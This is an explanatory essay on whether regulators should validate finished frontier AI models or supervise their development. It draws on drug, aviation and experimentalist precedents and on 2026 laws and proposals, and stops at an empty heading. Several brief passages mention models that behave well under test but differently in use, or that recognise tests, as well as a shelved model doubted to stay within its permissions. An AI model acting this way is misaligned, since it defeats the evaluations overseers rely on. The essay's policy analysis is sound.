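# Should regulators validate finished frontier AI systems or supervise their development?

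## What it means to validate a system or to develop it with a regulator

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments can oversee the companies that build them in two broad ways. Under validation, or gatekeeping, officials test a finished system against criteria set beforehand and can refuse its release. Under developmental supervision, officials follow a system while the company builds and uses it, and revise their requirements as evidence comes in. In co-development, a strong form of supervision, the regulator also helps shape the system, its tests or its safeguards. Drug agencies work mostly by validation and bank examiners mostly by supervision, and people who write about AI borrow from both.

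### One model under two regimes

Suppose a company starts training a model called Heron in January and has a working system by May. Its own engineers start using Heron in June, the company wants to sell access in September, and it plans a December update that will let Heron browse the web and run programs for hours unattended.

Under validation, the agency published its criteria the year before. Heron must not give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon or break into more than a set share of practice networks, and its safeguards must hold for a set number of hours against the agency's own attackers. Until July, the agency sees only what the company brings to meetings. The company then hands over a fixed copy of Heron with the results of its own tests. The agency's testers get round the safeguards in an afternoon, and the agency refuses the release. The company adds a filter,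 retrains the model to decline the kinds of requests the testers used, and applies again. The agency grants a licence in October.

That refusal disrupted little, because nobody outside the company yet relied on Heron. Withdrawing the licence in December would be far more disruptive, because hospitals and software firms have by then built products on the model. This growing difficulty is usually called lock-in. The update also raises a problem. Either a Heron that works unattended is a new product and must pass the gate again, or the old licence covers it and the agency has tested only a system that the company no longer sells. The agency also had no say during the months when engineers used Heron inside the company.

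Under developmental supervision, the company tells the regulator in January that training has begun. Officials set the goal that Heron must not materially help anyone cause mass casualties, and the company proposes how it will show that Heron meets it. In March a checkpoint (a saved copy of the half-trained model) is much better at hacking than the company forecast. The regulator orders tighter protection of the model's files and a harder test before engineers may use it. In June the regulator allows internal use with full logs, and in September a release to a few hundred customers with monthly reports. By November the reports show customers getting round a filter, so the regulator changes the requirement. When the company plans an update in December, it discusses the change with the regulator as part of the same supervision.

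These officials can easily undo many small decisions early on, such as a test plan, a permission for internal use, or the size of a release. But the company never has to prove its case before entering the market, and unless the law lets the officials stop the release, they may only be able to persuade, however closely they have watched. If the regulator's engineers had also written the harder hacking test in March or designed the filter, this would be co-development, and in November they would be judging work that was partly their own.

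### The stages at which oversight can enter

Heron's year follows the usual stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, over weeks or months and on thousands of chips. This produces a set of weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. At this stage, a regulator can examine the training plan, the security around the weights, the company's forecasts and any checkpoints. In post-training, the company trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards it for good answers. This gives the model most of its manner as an assistant, its habit of refusing some requests and much of its skill with tools. Tests run before post-training can therefore give a misleading picture of the model that customers will use.

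Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. Even at this stage, thieves can steal the weights, and a model with access to company computers can do damage there. The form of release matters to a regulator because a company that sells access through its own servers can switch the model off, while a company that publishes the weights cannot get them back. Updates after release may bring new weights or only new tools, filters and standing instructions around the old ones.

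The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, draws legal lines through this continuous process. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started such a training run. It "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, but access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so outside testers can examine a model before its legal release. A "substantially modified" version triggers new disclosures. Each large developer explains in a published framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, so California would initially leave the question about Heron's December update to the company.

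The main instrument at every stage is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester chooses tasks, sets the conditions (which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets, whether the safeguards are on), runs the model, scores the results and compares them with a threshold. The model may have to find flaws in software, for example, or paid experts may try to trick it into giving forbidden answers, a practice known as red-teaming. The company can run these tests itself or bring in outsiders. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes third-party evaluation as independent experts testing a model's performance, safety characteristics and vulnerabilities. An evaluation's result applies to the version and conditions tested, and does not by itself determine what happens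 next. The same hacking score could lead to a blocked release, a conversation or a line in a published document.

### When, in what role, and how finally

Arguments about the two regimes tend to conflate three questions: when the regulator gets involved; whether it judges the system, watches its development or helps with it; and whether its decision is final or provisional. The answers can vary independently, as these arrangements show.

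| Arrangement | When the regulator comes in | Its role | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | When the system is finished | Judges | Final unless reopened |
| Conditional approval | When the system is finished | Judges | Provisional until later evidence arrives |
| Early inspection | During development | Watches | Often none |
| Developmental supervision | During development and use | Watches and sets requirements | Provisional throughout |
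| Co-development | During development and use | Helps, and usually sets requirements too | Provisional throughout |

Inspecting a system early is very different from helping to develop it. A bank examiner reads the loan book without choosing the loans, and an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, can work inside an AI company without helping to design the model. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, recommends a similar arrangement, in which officials would have extensive access but no part in building the systems. Laboratories would keep detailed records of capabilities, red-team findings, safety evaluations and incidents. A government body could read these records in confidence, stay in continuous contact with the laboratories and require mitigations before a problem became a public crisis.

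Koonin prefers supervision to safety tests as a condition of release, which he thinks are unlikely to work given the breadth of the risks, the many uses of a model and the speed of development. He acknowledges that banks tolerate their examiners because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could relocate or publish its model. This is a serious objection, but it is weaker where the law governs who may sell in a large market, since a laboratory that moves abroad will still want customers there. A regulator that must approve models before they are sold already has this leverage, while a supervisor needs a separate source of it.

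Conditional approval is easiest to understand by comparison with the ordinary path of a new drug. Drug licensing is the standard example of approval regulation, in which a product needs a government licence that depends on required experiments. In the United States, a company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then files its plans for human trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects appear. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, usually assigned at random. The company then applies for approval with its trial data, manufacturing details and proposed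 label. FDA reviewers analyse the data themselves and may inspect the factories, typically over six to ten months. The agency then either approves the drug for stated uses or tells the company what the deficiencies are. After approval, it collects reports of side effects and can demand more studies, change the label or start proceedings to withdraw the drug. Even in this standard example, the regulator has an early say over whether trials in people may begin. But the company carries the burden of proof, and pharmacies sell the same molecule that patients took in Phase 3.

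Conditional approval changes only the last part of this path. The regulator lets the company sell on incomplete evidence if it agrees to produce the rest later. The FDA's version, accelerated approval, often rests on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as survival. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show whether patients really benefit. The agency still judges the product at the end of development, though its decision is provisional. The record of conditional approval is therefore evidence about provisional decisions more than about regulators who work alongside developers. An advocate of co-development who cites it needs a further argument for why it applies to that kind of work.

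### What the law requires in December 2026

In California, New York and the European Union, a company may release a frontier model without a regulator's prior approval. The law mainly requires companies to disclose information.

SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026 (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state's Office of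 Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and penalties reach $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) read the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while officials still know too little to write detailed rules.

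New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern but is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an oversight office with power to write further rules. It also requires large developers to register. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about how the model behaves. New York opened registration in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney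 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Stronger proposals have mostly failed in the states. CSIS recounts how legislators removed mandatory third-party evaluation from both the California and New York bills, and how California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Illinois has gone further with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the law but does not decide whether a model is fit for release. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

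The European Union comes closest to developmental supervision. Under its AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, which may be well before release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office first holds "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand access to a model for evaluation, require mitigations, and have a provider restrict,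 withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The recent AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change these powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the terms used above, European officials come in early, mostly watch and advise, and can use their power to undo only after something has gone wrong or the talks have failed.

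In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary pre-release review that stops short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some senators want to go further with a draft bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

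## The case for validating finished systems

The draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, but officials can use such a power well only if they know which models are unsafe. Supporters of validation reply that a gate produces much of the knowledge it needs. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer knows more about its model than the public or the government does.
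2. A developer that needs permission to sell will produce evidence that it would not otherwise produce.
3. If officials fix the criteria before the tests, neither side can move the target once the results are in.
4. Officials who did not build the model can refuse it.

Supporters of validating finished systems argue that a regulator should test the finished system and then decide whether the company may sell it. This assumes that the company will keep selling roughly the system that the regulator tested, which is doubtful when companies update their models so often.

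### Why a veto produces evidence

In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) compares the period before that law with the present, in which AI companies largely decide for themselves how to test their models.

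Massengill had never run the test, so it had no bad result to disclose. A duty to disclose would therefore have achieved little, whereas a regulator's veto gives companies a reason to test.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as two powers combined. The regulator requires a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow that step. Current AI law has examples of each power without the other. California makes large developers publish risk assessments but does not make release depend on them. New York will keep unregistered developers out of the state without examining how their models behave.

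The two powers work together because a regulator usually wants more certainty than the company does. Suppose that a release would earn a developer $1 billion, and that a disaster would cost the developer $5 billion but the public $50 billion. The developer comes out ahead on average if the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent. If the release is also worth about $1 billion to the public, the public comes out ahead only if the chance is below 2 per cent. A developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent may well release the model at once, especially if a rival is close behind. If a licence requires the chance to be below 2 per cent, the developer earns nothing from the release until testing, or fixing the faults that tests reveal, brings the estimate down that far. Most of the cost of such a regime therefore comes from the experiments run before the decision, as Carpenter and Ezell point out.

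They add that a drug company will return to the same regulator with its next product. A good reputation can raise its chance of approval and shorten the wait, so even a very profitable company has reason to behave well. This incentive should be stronger in AI, where companies replace their best models far more often than drug companies launch new drugs. The incentive is much weaker for promises about a product already on sale, and drug companies often fail to finish the studies they owe after approval.

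Carpenter and Ezell analyse approval regulation but do not advocate it for AI. They argue that it works for drugs because officials can identify the product and its maker, have tests that measure the risks, and can see whether the company has run those tests. It is also hard to sell an unapproved drug unnoticed, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. In 2024 they thought that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions. Some of their doubts have since weakened, because New York's registration rules make the large developers easy to identify and training a frontier model takes data centres that are hard to hide. Their doubt about whether the tests can measure the risks is harder to answer.

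The power to refuse also matters because the people who build a product want to launch it. Salvador cites press reports that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had no stake in the launch of thalidomide and declined to approve it in the early 1960s. The drug turned out to cause birth defects. Most cases were abroad, and 17 were in the United States.

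Salvador also relies on the record of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify each new type of aircraft. At the time of writing, there had been two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also keep passengers alive, and the count leaves out the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

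### Why the criteria should come before the results

Medical statistics offers a clear argument for fixed criteria. Suppose a company tests a useless drug and declares an effect if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the company tests the data once, at the end of each trial, about 50 in every 1,000 trials will find an effect that does not exist.

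Now let the company test the accumulating data five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as a test comes out positive. The first look produces the same 50 false alarms. In some of the remaining 950 trials, the running result later drifts over the line by luck. The total reaches 83 by the second look, 107 by the third, 126 by the fourth and 142 by the fifth, according to the lecture notes on clinical trials by Zhang. The rate of false alarms has risen from 5 to about 14 per cent, although the company ran each test correctly. (These figures count apparent harm as well as apparent benefit, but much the same happens if only benefit counts.)

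The rate rises because the company stops at a lucky moment, before the result can drift back. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of this effect in 1969, and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their figure of 19 per cent for ten looks. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain eventually.

Researchers can correct for this by fixing the number of looks at the data in advance and using a stricter significance threshold at each one. McPherson showed in 1974 that, with ten planned looks, lowering the threshold from 5 per cent to 1.07 per cent brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 per cent (James Lind Library, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*).

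An AI developer that keeps adjusting a model against the regulator's test has a similar advantage. Suppose an unsafe model passes the test only 5 per cent of the time. The developer fails, makes a change that alters the model's answers without making it any safer, and applies again. The chance of at least one pass is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵) after five attempts and 40 per cent after ten. It rises faster than with repeated looks at one trial, because those looks share most of their data, while each attempt here is independent. To hold the overall chance at 5 per cent across five attempts, the regulator would need a test that an unsafe model passes only about 1 per cent of the time.

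A developer that learns which questions its model failed can train the model to pass them without making it much safer. Suppose the regulator tries 200 attacks on a model's safeguards, and 30 succeed. The developer trains the model to resist those 30 and easily passes the same test. If that training doesn't generalise to other attacks, about 15 per cent of untried attacks will still work. Fixing faults is a good reason to test a model, but a test used to guide repairs can't show whether they were enough. The regulator therefore needs to publish the standard in advance, keep the questions secret and use new ones after each repair.

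Fixed criteria also protect the developer. If a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of failing any single test by accident, it has about a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of twenty. A hostile or timid agency could therefore refuse almost any model if it were free to keep adding tests until the model failed one.

None of this requires the regulator to wait for a finished system. Medical researchers also look at results during a trial, and the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that an independent committee review them using methods set out in the trial's protocol. A supervisor who follows a model through training could likewise commit to tests and pass marks in advance. The statistical objection is to changing the pass mark after seeing the score, which is a real danger for any regime that revises its requirements as evidence comes in.

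### A licence in five stages

The idea of an "FDA for AI" gained prominence in 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, proposed one to Congress, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the company supported licensing. Salvador turned the idea into a detailed procedure, modelled mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the procedure, which would apply to any model that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 computing operations.

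While designing the model, the company consults the agency informally and reports how much computing power it expects to use. If this exceeds the threshold, the company needs a second approval before it starts training. Its application describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The company must also forecast how well the model will perform at several checkpoints, with a margin of error for each forecast.

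During training, the agency compares these forecasts with the results. If a forecast is wrong, the company must revise its later ones, and a model that is much more capable than expected may need tighter security or a pause. Salvador argues that this gives companies a reason to forecast honestly, since forecasting too high commits them to expensive precautions and forecasting too low risks a pause.

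In the same months, the agency prepares for the final tests by writing a "certification basis", a list of every requirement the model must satisfy, and the company plans experiments to show that the model satisfies them. In aviation, these requirements can be exact. On part of the take-off path, a plane with two engines must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent, and emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380. Salvador does not provide an equivalent list for AI and suggests that early versions may have to rely on broader principles.

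Once training ends, the company runs the planned experiments. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments without telling the company beforehand which ones. Over time it can also build its own private tests. If the model fails a requirement, the company can ask to release it in a more limited way or to change it, which means repeating a large sample of the earlier tests. Approval comes with a document stating where and how the company may use the model.

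The final stage lasts as long as the model is in use. The company reports incidents and repeats capability tests with the newest techniques. The agency inspects the company's sites and can suspend the licence.

Salvador's procedure is much closer to developmental supervision than the phrase "approval regulation" suggests. The agency advises on a model's design, can interrupt its training and writes its requirements while observing its development. The agency fixes these requirements before the final tests, which protects against the repeated-testing problem, but the company has months to argue for requirements it already expects to meet. Salvador wants a general code, written in advance, to supply the standard requirements, which would limit that bargaining. Until regulators have written the code, the procedure relies heavily on officials to resist pressure from a company they deal with every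 week.

### Who supports a gate in 2026

The most detailed current proposal comes from Anthropic, a company that would be subject to it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes that a qualified third party should test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. In November Amodei extended the plan to cover risky training as well as release.

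Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the June essay, is more cautious about the veto. It would require large developers to test for the four dangers, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it. Anthropic worries that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

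Anthropic offers several options for giving an agency the power to stop a release. The agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One optional safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and another would require it to go to court first.

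With both safeguards in place, this would not be approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. An overworked agency delays releases under a licensing system, because a model stays off the market until the agency approves it. Anthropic's more limited options allow a model to go on sale unless the agency finds a violation and acts on it, so an overworked agency would let releases through. American drug law had a similar weakness under the 1938 act, which gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide.

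Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton had heard the idea at a private briefing with US senators, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), and he wants companies to prove that a model is safe before release while AI development continues. He noted that a drug company does about a billion dollars' worth of work to persuade the FDA and said that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

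According to the same article, OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. So companies do sometimes withhold their own products, but without required validation before release, the public depends on each company making that choice even when a competitor may not.

### Harms that nobody can yet specify

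A regulator can only test for dangers that someone has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its frequency. For frontier AI, experts may be unable to estimate the probability of a known danger or even to list the dangers. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn that a model may learn during training to behave well in tests but differently in use.

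Amodei accepts that this objection was right in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. He argues that this changed in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. Lawmakers can now write binding rules for specific dangers and add others later.

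The history of drug regulation gives this reply some support. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, Congress began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products from sale. It added a review of safety in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, while pharmacology and statistics were still developing. But regulators had decades to learn, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is a poor plan if the first serious failure could be catastrophic.

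The reply is much better for some dangers than for others. A tester can give a model a practice network and see whether it breaks in, and a success is strong evidence of danger. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model that recognises the test may behave well until it is over. One clear demonstration of danger can justify refusing approval, but granting it requires confidence about everything the testers did not see. Requiring approval can therefore help stop models with known dangerous abilities, even if nobody can certify that the others are safe. Officials would do better to describe a pass as "no listed danger found" than as "certified safe", the phrase in the title of Salvador's report.

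### The cost of delay

Drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, according to Amodei. A review anywhere near that long would make a frontier model obsolete before anyone could buy it. Even a two-month review can matter. If a company releases a major version every six months, customers wait for a third of the time that the version would have been the company's best. If it releases one every two months, they wait for all of that time.

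Delay can also make people less safe. A new model may refuse dangerous requests more reliably than the one it replaces, and security teams may need it to find flaws before attackers do. These losses are easy to overlook because people who would have benefited from a product the regulator rejected rarely know it, while the victims of a dangerous product it approved are visible.

Salvador replies that an agency can do much of its work while the company is still developing the model. Training lasts for months, which leaves time to agree on requirements and experiments, and the company can submit each result as soon as it is ready. The threshold also exempts most models. The comparison with drugs exaggerates the delay. Drug trials are slow largely because patients take months or years to get better or worse, whereas testers can run thousands of attempts on a model in a day. Tests that depend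 on human experts will take longer, as will studies of how people behave after months of using a model, but few of these need to take years.

These replies justify a review lasting weeks for an occasional major model, but not a full review of every small update. Salvador would let companies keep a model in use while the agency tests routine changes. The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, as when a model's weights are published, and weaker where the company can switch the model off.

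### The advantage to large companies

A fixed review cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million, they add 2 per cent to a $1 billion project and 40 per cent to a $50 million one. Costs on the scale of Hinton's billion-dollar comparison would put the frontier out of reach for all but the richest companies. The incentives that make a veto effective also favour firms that already have an approved product. If a good reputation speeds up approval, newcomers wait longer. Salvador would also let the agency adjust its scrutiny to the applicant's experience.

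The usual remedy is an exemption. Anthropic would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Salvador mentions subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost of compliance. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a start-up could compete for some time without dealing with the regulator, which largely answers the objection that the proposal would keep new companies out. The exemption does not help a company just crossing the thresholds, which would have to comply in full while its established rivals already had staff and procedures in place.

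The exemption also creates a gap in safety, because a company's size is only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. Salvador notes that Gopher, a leading 2021 model with 280 billion parameters, was weaker than Mistral-7B, a late-2023 model with only 7 billion. If the cost of building a model with given capabilities keeps falling, a company too small for the rules will eventually be able to build one as dangerous as those that now need testing. Anthropic recognises the problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may have to replace the one based on computing power. Its proposed limits on revenue and spending would still exempt a small developer with a dangerous model, so lawmakers who adopted them would accept some risk in exchange for more competition. A free government test for any model that crosses a danger threshold would be a better compromise, since it would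 cover small developers without charging them what large ones can afford.

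## Experimentalist governance and the case for supervising development

Experimentalist governance is the theory that best supports supervising development. The case for validating finished systems assumes that a developer knows more about its model than officials do, but experimentalist governance starts from cases in which neither knows what hazards to test for. A regulator with a veto can make a company run a test only if somebody knows which test to run. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen 2015) argues that in these cases the regulator has to get companies to search for hazards together and to notice early signs of the ones they missed.

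Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia University, has developed the theory with co-authors since the 1990s. *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017) traces it to the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that governments should treat policies as working hypotheses, and to organisations such as Toyota that rewrite their procedures when something goes wrong. The theory's main criticism of ordinary rules is that they become outdated. According to *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998), a safety standard is often a hard-won compromise between an industry and its critics, so nobody wants to reopen it and it stays in force after the technology it describes is obsolete.

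### How the cycle works

*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) finds the same four-part cycle in many areas of European law, from energy to food safety. Three imaginary AI developers can show how the cycle might work for frontier models.

Officials and companies, with any outsiders whose knowledge they need, first agree on a broad goal and a provisional way to measure it. Here the goal is that a novice should get no real help towards a biological weapon, and the measure is how many hours a paid team of attackers needs to get round a model's safeguards.

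Each company then chooses how to pursue the goal. Company A trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, Company B adds a filter that reads every answer, and Company C combines a filter with checks on suspicious accounts. Officials allow this variety because they do not know which method works best, and requiring everyone to use the same one would prevent them from finding out.

In return, the companies report their results and defend their choices to the regulator and to one another. Suppose the attackers need 5 hours to succeed against company A, 30 against B and 80 against C. A has to explain why it cannot do what C does. It may have a good reason, such as hospital customers who need frank answers about infections, but it may not. Without the comparison, A could tell the regulator that 5 hours was the best anyone could manage.

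The group then revises the requirements, the measure and sometimes the goal. If attackers learn to spread one dangerous question over twenty innocent-looking conversations, a test of single conversations no longer measures much, and the group replaces it. These revisions avoid the statistical objection to moving the pass mark if officials apply each new mark only to the next round of tests.

Dorf and Sabel propose revising requirements through what they call a rolling best-practice rule. In one version, the best current result becomes the standard, and after a grace period A and B must match C's 80 hours. In another, the regulator concentrates on the worst performers and keeps raising the minimum. Either way, a company that improves forces its rivals to spend money catching up, so each company has a commercial reason to improve. A fixed demand for 200 hours by 2028 would work less well, because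 all three companies could do nothing and then claim the target was impossible.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it compares companies only with one another. If 80 hours is the best that anyone can do, and a determined group of terrorists can spend 100, all three companies can meet the standard without being safe. Officials can use a rolling rule to identify which developer is behind, but not to decide whether the leader's model should be on sale.

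The cycle also depends on companies reporting failures they have reason to hide. American airlines and the FAA have had a partial solution since 1997. Airline employees report departures from procedure that managers and officials would almost certainly have missed, and the agency promises them leniency. A committee from the airline, the agency and the employee's union agrees on what to fix, and the agency's member decides if they cannot agree. Sabel and colleagues regard such reports as the foundation of regulation under uncertainty, since a near miss can reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for.

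Dorf and Sabel recommended their method for products that companies replace faster than anyone can fully test them, such as computers and software, and for products whose first failure could be catastrophic. Frontier models fit both descriptions. They based the method on food processing, where a producer lists the points at which contamination could enter, monitors each one and tightens the controls as it learns. Producers and regulators can do this before a finished product exists. Dorf and Sabel call the arrangement "codevelopment" and want officials to work publicly alongside the people they regulate. But the theory does not require officials to help design anything. Norway's offshore safety regulator, discussed below, watches companies closely but refuses to propose solutions, because a company that adopted an official solution might stop looking for a better one.

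### Why companies would take part

Company A has little reason to join a scheme that will show it in last place. Experimentalist theory addresses this problem with a penalty default, a fallback rule harsh enough that companies prefer to cooperate. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, describe it as an alternative that none of the parties wants and that leaves them with much less control over their fate.

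Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It set an initial timetable and required its members to reassess the controls every four years. Specialist committees judged whether substitutes would work for refrigerators, solvents and fire extinguishers. In the early years, countries that stayed out or failed to cooperate risked trade sanctions or the loss of financial support.

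Suppose that honest participation costs an AI developer $20 million a year. The fallback is a ban on selling any new model until officials have tested it for six months, which would cost the developer $500 million. The developer is better off taking part if it thinks refusing has more than a 4 per cent chance of triggering the ban. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent, it is better off refusing, even though the ban would cost far more than participation.

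A penalty default can be a crude rule, since its purpose is to make companies avoid it. But officials may also dislike the crude rule, and companies will notice if they seem reluctant to use it. A power to refuse release would make a good fallback for frontier AI because a legislature could defend it as a sensible policy in its own right.

### Whether frontier AI meets the theory's conditions

Experimentalists recommend the cycle only for some problems. In *Experimentalist governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) present it as a response to situations where nobody can set precise goals or methods in advance. They also think it works especially well where no single authority can impose an answer. De Burca and colleagues add that the parties should broadly agree on the outcome they want and worry more about the limits of their foresight than about who gains or loses.

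Frontier AI meets the condition of uncertainty for some dangers but not others. Loss of control is hard to test for, so companies and officials have good reason to try several methods and compare them. A fixed requirement is simpler for hacking because testers can measure a model's hacking ability directly, and an open-ended discussion would mostly give companies a reason to delay.

The condition about authority fits international agreements better than national regulation. Neither Washington nor Brussels nor Beijing can set rules for all the leading developers, but a legislature can impose requirements within its own market if it is willing to. That weakens this part of the case for an experimentalist national regulator.

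Comparison also requires enough companies. Suppose one kind of near miss happens once every 20 years per site on average. A hundred nuclear reactors would produce five a year, while five AI developers would produce one every four years. Developers can make up some of the difference by reporting smaller failures, and each runs many models and millions of conversations. Even so, with three or four companies it is hard to tell whether C did well because of its filter, its customers or luck.

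Officials can still learn by revising a common rule over time. Zeitlin and Rangoni compare European electricity and banking regulation in *EU regulation between uniformity, differentiation, and experimentalism*. They find that uniform rules may depend on such revision where uncertainty is high and countries' systems are closely connected. This version of experimentalism suits a small industry better because it needs less variety among companies, but it teaches officials less about methods that nobody has tried.

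Competition is probably a bigger obstacle than numbers. Dorf and Sabel assume that most hazards come from the same faults that cause waste. A leaking chemical plant loses its own product, so fixing the leak saves money as well as lives. This holds for some AI problems, since a model that ignores instructions is both dangerous and annoying to use, but not for a filter against biological weapons, which costs money to run and sometimes refuses a legitimate customer. Sabel and colleagues also warn that large, capable companies may prefer to keep their safety systems private, because sharing them could reveal valuable techniques to competitors. The leading AI developers have more reason than most companies to worry about this.

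### American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

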